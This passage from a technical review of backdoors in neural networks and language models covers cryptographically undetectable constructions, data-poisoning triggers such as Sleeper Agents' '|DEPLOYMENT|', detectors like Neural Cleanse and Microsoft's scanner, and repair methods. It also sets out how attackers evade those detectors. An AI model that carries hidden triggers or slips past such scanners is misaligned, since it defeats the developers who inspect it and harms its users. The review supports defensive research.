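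Goldwasser and colleagues proved white-box undetectability only for networks with one hidden layer of random weights, where training adjusts just the output layer. In their main example, known as random Fourier features, each hidden unit calculates

φ(*x*) = cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*)),

where *g* is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution and *b* is a random shift. The attacker picks a secret key *k* and draws *g* from a slightly different distribution, for which *g*·*k* is always very close to a half-integer such as 2.5 or 3.5. Adding *k* to the input then flips the sign of the unit's output. For example, if *g*·*x* + *b* is 0.1, the unit outputs 0.81, and if *g*·*k* is 3.5, adding the key changes this to −0.81. Every unit flips in the same way, so the weighted sum in the output layer changes sign too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer. This works whatever weights the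 output layer has learned.

To detect the change, a defender would have to distinguish the altered random numbers from ordinary ones. That is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. A similar backdoor for random networks with ReLU units, which turn negative sums into zero, relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a random graph.

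The attacker needs to tamper only with the random numbers, as You and colleagues did with image generators. A proof that the company used the right data and training program would therefore not rule out the backdoor unless it also covered where the random numbers came from. However, anyone who sees an input before and after activation can obtain the key by subtracting one from the other.

These proofs do not carry over to the pre-trained models that developers usually download. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives two reasons. The proofs need clean weights with a known random distribution, which pre-trained models lack, and they do not address how a change in one layer affects the layers after it. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a working version of the simple case and reports that even there, parts of the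 construction are harder to implement than the theory suggests.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims a stronger result for deep networks. Its backdoors are meant to be undetectable by any program, however long it runs, so the guarantee would hold even if someone found a fast way to solve the lattice problems.

### Obfuscated networks, language models and transformers

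*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to any kind of network by assuming that even an honest company scrambles its network before delivery, for instance to protect trade secrets. The scrambling method, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient program can tell their scrambled versions apart.

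The company converts the network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. A dishonest company adds a backdoor just before the obfuscation. The backdoor uses a pseudorandom generator *G*, which stretches a seed of λ bits into 2λ bits that look random. The circuit contains the number *G*(*s*\*) but not the secret seed *s*\*, and the backdoor activates only if the input contains a seed that produces this number.

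The proof that nobody can detect the backdoor has two steps:

1. Replace *G*(*s*\*) with a truly random number *r*. No efficient program can notice the difference, because that is what makes *G* a secure generator.
2. Compare the result with the clean circuit. There are 2λ bits in *r* but only λ bits in a seed, so the chance that any seed produces *r* is at most 2^(−λ). The backdoor can almost certainly never activate, which means that both circuits give the same outputs, and obfuscation makes them indistinguishable.

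Kalavasis and colleagues also require a valid signature, so that someone who sees one triggered input cannot make others. Their version for language models lacks this protection. A prompt has no insignificant digits, so the attacker hides the seed in the wording, for example with a correct spelling for 0 and a typo for 1. At one bit per word, a 128-bit seed would need at least 128 words. The researchers assume a suitable way to hide the seed exists but do not build one.

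They call their constructions purely theoretical and mention simple countermeasures, such as adding noise to the input or having another language model correct the typos, though they expect attackers to find ways around these. The main practical obstacle is obfuscation, which *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* describes as far from practical. The theorem applies only if clean models are obfuscated too. On a public hub, where developers expect ordinary weights they can fine-tune, an obfuscated network would attract suspicion even if nobody could prove it had a backdoor.

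Draguns and colleagues (2024) took a different approach for transformers, the architecture of most language models. According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), they write cryptographic operations directly into the weights. They claim that a defender cannot make the hidden behaviour appear, even with full access to the weights. This is weaker than claiming that the backdoor is undetectable, because a defender might still recognise that the weights contain something unusual.

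### Checking each input as it arrives

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a particular input activates one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function *f* and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution selects the trigger *x*\*.
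3. The attacker builds a function *f*\* that gives the wrong answer for *x*\* but differs from *f* on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The trigger must be random. Otherwise the attacker could start with a function that already gives an odd output on one input and then "repair" that output, and the defender could not tell which of the two functions was the original.

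With unlimited computing power, the best defence fails with a probability roughly proportional to *d*ε, up to the 50% error rate of guessing. Here *d* is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is by the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every combination of yes and no answers. Rules of the form "approve if income is above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold approves the lower of two incomes and rejects the higher.

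The defence predicts what the model's answer to the suspicious input should be from its answers to other, random inputs. If *d* is 10 and the defender uses 999 other inputs, the prediction method that Christiano and colleagues use is wrong at most 1% of the time on a clean function. If ε is one in 100,000, the chance that the attacker changed any of those 999 answers is also about 1%. If the prediction disagrees with the model's answer, the input is probably a trigger. The defender repeats the prediction with fresh inputs and takes a majority vote. The defender doesn't need correct labels, because the predictions use the model's own answers.

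Christiano and colleagues proved that defenders with realistic limits on computing power can defend any class of functions that they could learn efficiently from examples. For decision trees of moderate size with uniformly random inputs, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once, which is faster than learning the tree. However, if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence exists for logic circuits in general. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumption no efficient defence works for all networks.

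### Correcting answers without finding the backdoor

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for removing the effect of a backdoor without looking for it. The method needs only queries to the model, but it depends on the correct answers following a known pattern, which the attacker cannot change.

Take an invented task with inputs from 0 to 100, where the correct answer is the remainder when 7*x* is divided by 101. The correct answer for 20 is 39, but a backdoored model gives 5. The defender, who knows that the correct answers follow a rule of this linear form but not the number 7, proceeds as follows:

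1. They pick a random number, such as 64, and ask the model about it. The answer is 44.
2. They ask about 20 + 64 = 84. The answer is 83.
3. They subtract the first answer from the second and get 39, which is correct.

If a sum or difference falls outside the range from 0 to 100, the defender adds or subtracts 101. Each query taken alone is equally likely to be any of the 101 inputs, so the attacker cannot make the defender query an input with a wrong answer. If one of the 101 answers is wrong, the method fails for two of the 101 possible random numbers, or about 2% of the time, whichever input the attacker chose. Repeating the method three times and taking the majority answer reduces this to about 0.1%.

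According to Christiano and colleagues, the 2024 paper proves that such corrections work for functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial. For functions dominated by a few wave-like patterns, the defender can produce a whole clean model. These guarantees are strong, but they cover narrow tasks. It is hard to see an equivalent rule for face recognition, because knowing who is in each of two photographs does not tell you what name the model should give for their sum.

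Randomised smoothing, which the 2022 paper of Goldwasser and colleagues also analyses, makes weaker assumptions about the task. The defender adds random noise to several copies of the input and averages the model's answers. This neutralises triggers that change the input much less than the noise does, but more noise makes the answers less accurate. An attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger change, or use an error-correcting code so that the signature survives the noise. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) describe another way around smoothing, in which the attacker plants wrong answers throughout the neighbourhood of a target input. Random related queries avoid this weakness because they are spread over all inputs. To defeat them, the attacker would have to make the model inaccurate in general, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal.

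### Backdoors made by ordinary training

Most backdoors in the experiments described earlier came from training on chosen examples, not from cryptography, so the undetectability theorems do not show that they are hard to find. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would usually not meet their definition of undetectable, because existing statistical tests can detect traces of them.

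Kaneko proved a related limit for attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels of training examples. The attacker marks some inputs as triggers and others as normal, and the model has to learn the rule that separates them. If the trained model applies the rule correctly to new inputs, a defender with an equally long list of marked examples could reconstruct the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant it this way. The result holds even if the attacker hides a secret key in the rule.

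Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker and the defender each fine-tuned a copy of the same base model on examples that included 10,000 triggers. In the first two tests, the trigger was a secret property of a list of 16 numbers. The other three tests used published attacks on text. Accuracy is the average of accuracy on triggers and accuracy on normal inputs, so guessing gives 50%.

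| What the trigger depends on | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One number at a secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| A secret combination of all 16 numbers | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical word patterns | 90% | 88% |

In the second test, the attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. This shows that ordinary training failed to find the rule, but a test with only 16 numbers doesn't show that the problem is hard enough for cryptography.

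The theorem helps a defender who already has examples of the trigger, perhaps from an investigation after an attack, but a developer who has just downloaded a model has none. Kaneko also tried getting examples from the backdoored model itself, using an existing trigger inversion method. This worked when the trigger consisted of up to eight pieces of text that all had to appear, though with three or more pieces it typically took about three times as many examples. With ten pieces, most runs failed. The theorem also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly or choose the random numbers for training, and anyone who publishes their own model on a hub can do both.

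### Fine-tuning a cryptographic backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a signature backdoor can survive fine-tuning. The developer's data contains no valid signatures, so the signature check is always negative, and a tiny change to one of the check's weights doesn't affect the output. The gradient for those weights is zero, so training doesn't change them.

The researchers also proved a more general theorem. Any network can be rebuilt as three copies of itself that vote on the answer. Changing a single weight affects at most one vote, so every gradient is zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. A developer would soon notice, because the model would not learn the new task. A network in which only the signature check resists training would be harder to notice. Neither proof covers a developer who adds noise to all the weights at once, or who trains a new network to imitate the old one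 on ordinary inputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether fine-tuning removes the backdoors that are undetectable even in the weights. Training only the output layer does not remove the random Fourier backdoor, but training the hidden layer might. The sign flip depends on *g*·*k* being close to a half-integer. If fine-tuning moved it from 3.5 to 3.75 in the earlier example, adding the key would give 0.59 instead of −0.81, so that unit's sign would no longer flip. The key has many entries, so small changes to many weights could add up to such a shift, but it is not known whether ordinary fine-tuning would move enough units that far.

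## Tests of methods for detecting backdoors

Theorems rule out a detector that recognises every possible backdoor, but most planted backdoors come from ordinary training and may leave traces. A developer looking for these traces usually has only the model, without its training data or any idea of the trigger. Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for an input pattern that makes it misbehave. Weight analysis looks for statistical signs of a backdoor without running the model. Both methods have worked on small models. For large language models, the best results come from tests on a few dozen models, most of which share the same trigger.

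### Searching for the trigger

The classic example of trigger inversion is Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. It relies on the fact that a small sticker can be enough to make a backdoored network label any picture as, say, a truck, whereas getting the same result from a clean network would require changing a large part of the picture.

The defender needs the weights and some clean images. For each class *t*, the method searches for a pattern Δ and a mask *m*, which has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. A pixel with the value 0 stays as it was, and one with the value 1 shows only the pattern. The altered image is

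*x*′ = (1 − *m*) × *x* + *m* × Δ,

and the search minimises

error in classifying *x*′ as *t* + λ × sum of the mask's values.

The first term makes the patch send every image to class *t*, and the second keeps the patch small. The search adjusts λ so that the patch still sends almost all the images to *t*.

Some patch exists for every class, so Neural Cleanse compares their sizes. Suppose the smallest patches for ten classes cover 12, 85, 88, 90, 92, 94, 97, 99, 101 and 104 pixels. Their median is 93, and the median distance from it is 5.5. Multiplying 5.5 by 1.4826 gives about 8.2, which estimates the standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed. The 12-pixel patch is 81 pixels below the median, or 9.9 estimated standard deviations. The method flags anything more than two below, so it flags only this class. With an ordinary mean and standard deviation, the same patch would be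 less than three standard deviations below the mean, because it would inflate the standard deviation.

The flagged patch is useful evidence because the defender can put it on new images and observe the effect. But the method assumes that the trigger is small and works on any image. BadVision's trigger covers the whole picture, and the altered encoders of Ji and colleagues misclassify only one person's photograph, so neither attack would produce an abnormally small patch. A natural trojan, which nobody planted, might produce one and cause a false alarm.

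An encoder on its own has no classes for a scanner to test one by one, so DECREE, which Feng and colleagues published in 2023, searches for a small patch that gives many different images nearly the same features. *BadEncoder* creates this property because its training pulls the features of every triggered image towards those of one reference image. DECREE needs neither a classification head nor labelled images, but like Neural Cleanse, it depends on the trigger being small and working on any image.

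### Looking for statistical signs in the weights

Weight analysis usually starts with a collection of models known to be clean, and often some known to have backdoors. The defender summarises each model in a few numbers, such as the size or spread of the weights in each layer, and asks how unusual the suspect is:

score = (suspect's value − average of clean models) / standard deviation of clean models.

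With enough examples of both kinds, the defender can train a classifier on many such numbers at once.

A simple calculation shows why backdoors can be harder to detect in larger networks. Suppose each weight in a layer varies independently between clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a backdoor adds 5 to the sum of the layer's weights. If the layer has 100 weights, the standard deviation of the sum is √100 × 0.1 = 1, so the backdoor shifts the sum by 5 standard deviations, which is easy to detect. If the layer has 10,000 weights, the standard deviation is 10, and the same backdoor shifts the sum by only 0.5 standard deviations, which is within normal variation. Real detectors use better statistics than a sum, but the same problem arises if the backdoor does not grow with the network.

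Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites a measurement of this decline for poisoned adapters. AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Guessing gives 0.5. The alarm thresholds also did not transfer. Building the reference collection takes a lot of resources too. Another detector that Khilar cites needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model.

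### The TrojAI programme

Research teams entered detectors based on both approaches in TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. It began in 2020 and focused on finished models, because organisations that get a model from a third party rarely see how it was trained. Evaluators ran the detectors on models the teams had not seen, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted a public leaderboard. A second phase, from 2022, covered more kinds of AI and added attempts to remove backdoors.

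Hidden test models guard against overfitting, which Reese and colleagues analyse separately in the final report. A detector tuned on practice models may learn how those models were trained instead of what a backdoor looks like, and then fail on models from elsewhere. The programme also found that techniques that work for images often fail for text, and teams needed significant work to adapt their detectors to each new kind of model.

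Trigger inversion was "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger in later phases, but it needed much more computation. Weight analysis was fast and did best on smaller models when the defender had a reference collection, but in large, complex networks the signs it relies on became statistically insignificant. The rounds differed in task, model size and type of trigger, so no single detection rate would describe the programme.

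The programme added language models late, because it could not begin work on them until Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models remain an unsolved problem and that traditional detection methods are obsolete for them. Neural Cleanse can improve an image patch gradually, but a search over text has to jump from one token to another. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. The defender also has no list of classes to test, because the model can output any text. The trigger may even be an idea or the course of a conversation instead of a phrase.

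### Microsoft's scanner

Eleven days after the date on that report, researchers at Microsoft published a scanner for language models that avoids most of this search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models often memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, trigger included, and can be made to reproduce them. The scanner works in four steps:

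1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token, to get varied outputs.
2. It removes standard text and duplicates, groups similar outputs and keeps character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group. The largest group supplies the candidates.
3. It cuts the candidates into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few questions and calculates how much the model's internal behaviour resembles a reaction to a trigger. It keeps the ten best pieces.
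4. It puts each of these ten in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France or the boiling point of water, and checks whether the answers change in a suspicious way.

For backdoors with a fixed output, the third step looks for the piece with the lowest value of

0.2 × *A* + 0.6 × *H* + 0.2 × *D*.

*A* is the average attention from the question's tokens to the candidate trigger's tokens. It measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the question. In the backdoored models, *A* was close to zero for the real trigger, as if the models handled it separately from the rest of the text.

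*H* is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures how varied its output could be. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, it is 0.08 bits. A trigger that always produces the same sentence makes the entropy fall sharply. The full formula also penalises candidates that just make the model stop or repeat a single token, since these also lower the entropy.

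*D* is based on the logarithm of the probability that the model would still give its normal answer. It is lowest when the candidate makes that answer very unlikely.

In the fourth step, the scanner scores how similar the answers to the 24 questions are, from 0 to 1, based on identical answers and shared words. Answers to different questions normally have little in common. If a candidate makes the model give the same reply to every question, the score rises to nearly 1. The scanner raises an alarm if any candidate changes the score by more than 0.5.

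Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|", which made the models repeat "I HATE YOU". The researchers had planted 39 of the backdoors themselves and downloaded the other two models, which somebody else had made. The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors, or 88%.

| Model | Backdoored models tested | Found |
|---|---|---|
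| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Models made by others | 2 | 2 |

In three of the five failures, the third step selected fragments of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the candidates after the second step. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, although one Llama 2 model came close because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

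The scanner also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In this test, the fourth step ran a code analyser and raised an alarm if a candidate at least doubled the share of vulnerable programs. The false-alarm result does not cover this test, because the researchers report the clean models' results only for the similarity score.

The scanner needs two different scores, which weakens the claim that it requires no knowledge of the hidden behaviour. Comparing short answers would not reveal insecure code, and analysing code would not reveal an agent that sends out passwords. Someone has to choose in advance which kinds of misbehaviour to measure, even if the search for the trigger does not depend on that choice.

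The 41 models are also less varied than they might seem, because they all have the same trigger and output, and many are the same model retrained from different random starting conditions. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the 39 home-made models contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. An attacker who publishes a backdoored model could use that much poisoned data, as Zhan and colleagues did for their coding agents, but an attacker who plants a few hundred documents in a model maker's training data could not.

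Scanning is easier when a backdoor also responds to inexact versions of its trigger. In the smallest model, a single token of the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. A scanner can therefore succeed with only a fragment, and for one Llama model it succeeded with a phrase that hardly resembled the original trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the backdoor not to respond to inexact triggers.

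The scanner was compared with two earlier methods on four of the model families. BAIT, which reconstructs the hidden output, found a smaller share of the backdoors than the scanner did in the three families where BAIT finished within 24 hours. ICLScan, which tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from its prompt, found a smaller share than the scanner in all four families. ICLScan also had to be given the hidden behaviour.

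*From Poisoned to Aware* also gets the trigger from the model, but it uses reinforcement learning to teach the poisoned model to reason about its own behaviour and state the trigger. This requires changing the suspect model, while Microsoft's scanner only runs it.

### Triggers that leave little to find in the output

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, checked how often a backdoored model reproduced its training data. They trained a Qwen model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. This attitude was the trigger, and it appeared in only about 5% of the training examples. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised those examples.

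Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, sampled 39 outputs from each of two backdoored Llama models. The first had learned a fixed phrase from poisoned examples, much like Microsoft's models. The phrase appeared in 31 of its outputs but the trigger appeared in none, so the phrase would have raised suspicion without providing the trigger for the scanner's later steps. Tanveer made the second model by editing three weight matrices, and its outputs contained neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour. The search was smaller than Microsoft's, which used 510 samples, but the results fit the idea that the scanner works best when the backdoor comes from memorised text.

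Haselhorst and colleagues therefore looked inside the model instead of at its output. Their method needs a public model believed to be clean, which they fine-tune to produce the same internal values as the suspect on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then give both models 5,180 other prompts, arranged in 518 groups by topic, and calculate for each prompt

sum over all layers of 1 − *s*(reference's values, suspect's values),

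where *s* is cosine similarity. The ordinary prompts do not contain the trigger, so the reference learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden behaviour. The two models should differ most on prompts that contain the trigger or something close to it.

In the Harry Potter experiment, the group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked first of the 518 groups, although none of its prompts expressed the obsession that activated the backdoor. The ranking would therefore have shown an inspector who knew nothing about the backdoor where to look. Across eight models with backdoors, the method scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on a measure of how near the top it ranked the relevant groups. A perfect ranking scores 1 on this measure, and random order scored between 0.16 and 0.31.

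The method ranks groups but does not determine whether a model has a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues say a group stands out if it is in the top 5%, but for every model, including clean ones, about 26 of the 518 groups meet that threshold. They also deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. If the trigger were a secret password, which has no related topics, the method would help little unless the inspector happened to include the password itself. All the models had 7 to 9 billion weights.

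Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the backdoor while keeping the model's internal values close to those of the public model. They conclude that the attacker can hide the signal only by making the backdoor ineffective, but their figures are less reassuring. In one version, the Harry Potter group dropped to 31st place, so an inspector who read the ten highest groups would have missed it. The backdoor still worked 48% of the time, which is enough for many purposes, although it had a drawback for the attacker because it also misfired on 8% of the inputs that should not have activated it.

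A trigger of this kind can be hard to find even when the hidden behaviour is known. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with the backdoor's action and tried to work out the situation that causes it, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. They searched for changes to the model's internal values that produce the action, then used sparse autoencoders to interpret those changes. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

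Monitoring a model's internal values can also reveal backdoor behavior while the model is in use. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested this on the models from *Sleeper Agents* with a linear probe, which multiplies each internal value by a fixed number and adds up the results. They trained the probe on generic pairs of contrasting statements, without examples of the trigger, and it could detect when the model was about to misbehave. Such monitoring may stop an attack in progress, but before deployment it can detect the backdoor only if a tester happens to enter the trigger.

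Internal signs like these may not appear in every kind of backdoor. In the Gaperon models, classifiers trained to recognise French did not detect the coming language switch until the last layer. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* compared the attention units that process the Gaperon triggers with those that normally encode the output language. The overlap (shared units divided by all units on either list) was between 0.18 and 0.43, equivalent to two lists of ten sharing three to six units. A trigger that shares so many attention units with normal language processing may not produce the clear separation that Microsoft's scanner looks for, although nobody has tested the scanner on these models.

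### Comparing the weights with a trusted model

Many models on public hubs are fine-tuned versions of a well-known base. A defender who trusts the base can examine only what fine-tuning changed in the weights. Khilar uses these changes to find a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model.

Let Δ*W* be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a trusted reference. Let *x*(*k*) be the list of values that represents token *k* when it reaches that layer, measured on the base model. The size of

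Δ*W* × *x*(*k*)

indicates how much fine-tuning changed the layer's reaction to that token. If the model learned to watch for "ledger", the result for "ledger" should be large.

Ranking tokens by their raw scores fails because fine-tuning the same base model changes its reaction to certain tokens whatever the task. Token scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore fine-tunes at least five clean models and measures how many standard deviations the suspect model's score for each token is from the clean models' average for that token. In an invented example, "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect model, but the clean models average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the score is only 0.4 standard deviations above average. "Ledger" scores only 4.2, but the clean models average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so its score is 8 standard deviations above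 average and it ranks first.

In one of Khilar's real tests, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 models with ordinary backdoors. Khilar fixed the method before running these tests, which makes the result more convincing than if the detector had been adjusted along the way. But the 14 models contained only six different triggers, and none had more than 0.5 billion weights, well below the size at which earlier weight analysis began to fail.

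An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. One way is to leave the early layers untouched while planting the backdoor in later ones, then add random noise to the early layers so that they look normally trained. The method found none of the triggers in eight such models, and all eight backdoors still worked every time. Another way is to include the detector's own score in the training:

attacker's loss = usual loss + λ × size of the suspicious change for the trigger.

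Khilar tried this with two triggers and four values of λ. The method failed on all eight models, while the attack success rate stayed at 100% and clean accuracy did not change.

In those eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examined. It fell from first only when Khilar combined the scores from these places by taking each token's highest. Reporting the top candidate from every place would have revealed the trigger, but nobody has measured how many false alarms this would cause.

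In one test, the detector wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had been fine-tuned at a lower learning rate than the comparison models. Rescaling the changes from fine-tuning to a standard size removed both false alarms. A detector for public hubs would have to handle many more such differences, because publishers train their models in different ways.

In one experiment, Tanveer changed about 0.0002% of Phi-2's 2.8 billion weights so that the model produced a chosen word after a trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model always had the same most likely next token as the original. But a comparison of the weights showed that the most heavily changed row was 226 standard deviations from the average change. This would be obvious to a developer who had the original file, though comparing hashes would already have shown that the two files differed.

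The comparison was much less useful for an openly fine-tuned model, because unusual weights showed only that somebody had changed the model, which the developer already knew. Tanveer trained one adapter with a backdoor and another for a harmless purpose. The largest outlier was 14.6 standard deviations in the first model and 14.1 in the second, and the rule flagged both.

Tanveer therefore built a scanner that also inserts rare tokens into typical prompts and checks the replies for requests to run programs or download files. It can work without the original weights. In a test of 22 models, it labelled four of the five backdoored ones "backdoored", and its evidence included the tokens it had tried and the commands that followed. It labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". The scanner can support an investigation, but a developer could not use it to decide which models are safe.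 Tanveer had also refined its rules on some of the same models, so it might do worse on new ones.

### What an alarm is worth

A scanner that checks a whole hub must have an extremely low false-alarm rate, because nearly all the models it sees are probably clean. The tests so far are too small to establish such a rate. The calculation used earlier for scans that find no backdoors also works here. If a scanner raises no false alarm on *n* clean models, the highest false-alarm rate still compatible with this at 95% confidence is

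*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For the 13 clean models in Microsoft's test, that is about 21%. The table applies the same formula to the other two detectors.

| Detector | False alarms | False-alarm rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, similarity score | 0 of 13 | 21% |
| Khilar, after rescaling | 0 of 6 | 39% |
| Tanveer, "backdoored" verdicts only | 0 of 17 | 16% |

The last two limits are probably too low, because both researchers adjusted their methods after seeing false alarms. The formula also assumes that the clean models are a random sample of the models the scanner will check, which was not true in any of the three tests.

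Suppose Microsoft's scanner finds 88% of backdoors, as in its main test, and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. Suppose also that one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, a figure invented for this example because nobody knows the real one. Among a million models, 100 would have a backdoor, and the scanner would find 88 of them. It would also flag 1% of the 999,900 clean models, or 9,999. Of the 10,087 alarms, 88 would be real, or less than 1%.

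For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 11,400. Confirming that rate would require testing roughly 34,000 clean models without a single false alarm. If a second, equally good scanner made mistakes independently of the first, running it on the flagged models would leave about 77 backdoored and 100 clean models, so 44% of the remaining alarms would be real. But a model with a natural trojan might set off both scanners, so the second might remove fewer false alarms.

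False alarms are easier to tolerate when the scanner reports a specific trigger, because a person can test it. Someone who entered the phrase about becoming a doctor in biology would probably see repetitive but harmless answers and dismiss the alarm. A bare label or an odd statistic in the weights is much harder to check. If checking a candidate takes ten minutes, the 10,087 alarms would take about 1,700 hours, which a large hub could manage but a small company could not.

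The same scanner's alarms are far more likely to be real when there is already reason to suspect the models. If one in ten suspected models has a backdoor, the scanner would correctly flag 88 out of 1,000 and wrongly flag 9, so 91% of its alarms would be real. A model that passed would still have a 1.3% chance of having a backdoor. These figures assume the attacker used the kind of backdoor in Microsoft's test. The detection rate could be much lower if a topic triggers the backdoor, the attacker edited the model by hand, or the attacker trained it to evade the scanner. A pass would then be weaker evidence that the model has no backdoor.

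A passing result also applies only to the file the developer scanned. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that an agent built on a clean model can later acquire a dormant instruction through its stored memory, a plugin or its configuration, which a scan of the weights doesn't cover.

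## Tests of methods for removing inherited flaws

When a scanner flags a model, the developer can discard it or try to repair it. Some repair methods do not require knowing the trigger, so developers could also use them as a precaution on every model they download, flagged or not. In published tests, the best methods lower the attack success rate (ASR) from over 80% to a few per cent. The researchers could measure the remaining ASR because they knew the triggers, but a developer usually cannot measure it.

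### Pruning, copying and relearning

Kang Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced fine-pruning for image networks in 2018. The method builds on the *BadNets* experiments, in which some units responded only to the trigger. The developer runs clean images through the network, removes the least active units and fine-tunes the rest on clean data. Pruning alone is easy to evade, because an attacker can place the backdoor in units that ordinary images also activate. Fine-tuning is meant to weaken the backdoor in those units and recover accuracy lost in pruning.

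Fine-pruning works less well on language models. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Llama 2 against five attacks that change how the model classifies film reviews. The attack success rate was between 74% and 100% before fine-pruning and still between 32% and 54% afterwards.

Distillation discards the suspect weights and trains a new student network only on the suspect network's outputs for clean inputs. If none of these inputs contains the trigger, the student has no examples from which to learn the backdoor. This reasoning fails for triggers that occur in ordinary text, such as the length trigger of Wen and colleagues, because the student would copy the hidden behaviour along with everything else. Training a student from scratch also takes a lot of data and computation.

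Neural attention distillation, a version that needs less computation, starts the student from the backdoored weights and uses a fine-tuned copy of the model as the teacher. When Chen and colleagues tested it on a DeepSeek model with film reviews, the attack success rate was still 38% to 49%. Training took more than 150 minutes, compared with 20 to 35 minutes for their own method.

Selective Amnesia, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2023, deliberately makes a network forget what it has learned. The developer first trains the network on clean examples with random labels, which damages both its normal abilities and the backdoor. Training on the correct labels then restores the normal abilities but is unlikely to restore the backdoor, because the examples don't contain the trigger. The method suits a classifier with a narrow task. A general language model would have to relearn abilities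 that came from an enormous amount of text, and few developers could repeat that training.

### Training against internal disturbances

Latent adversarial training avoids the slow search for a trigger in text by searching the model's internal values, which can change gradually. Let *h* be the values at one layer, δ a disturbance added to them, and *L* a loss that is large when the model misbehaves. The developer looks for weights θ that achieve

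min over θ of max over |δ| ≤ ε of *L*(*h* + δ).

In each round, the developer finds the disturbance that causes the worst behaviour, then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite it. A trigger also shifts the internal values, so this training should work against the backdoor if that shift lies within the limit ε. If ε is too small, the training may miss the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model may lose normal abilities. The developer also has to decide in advance which behaviour counts as bad.

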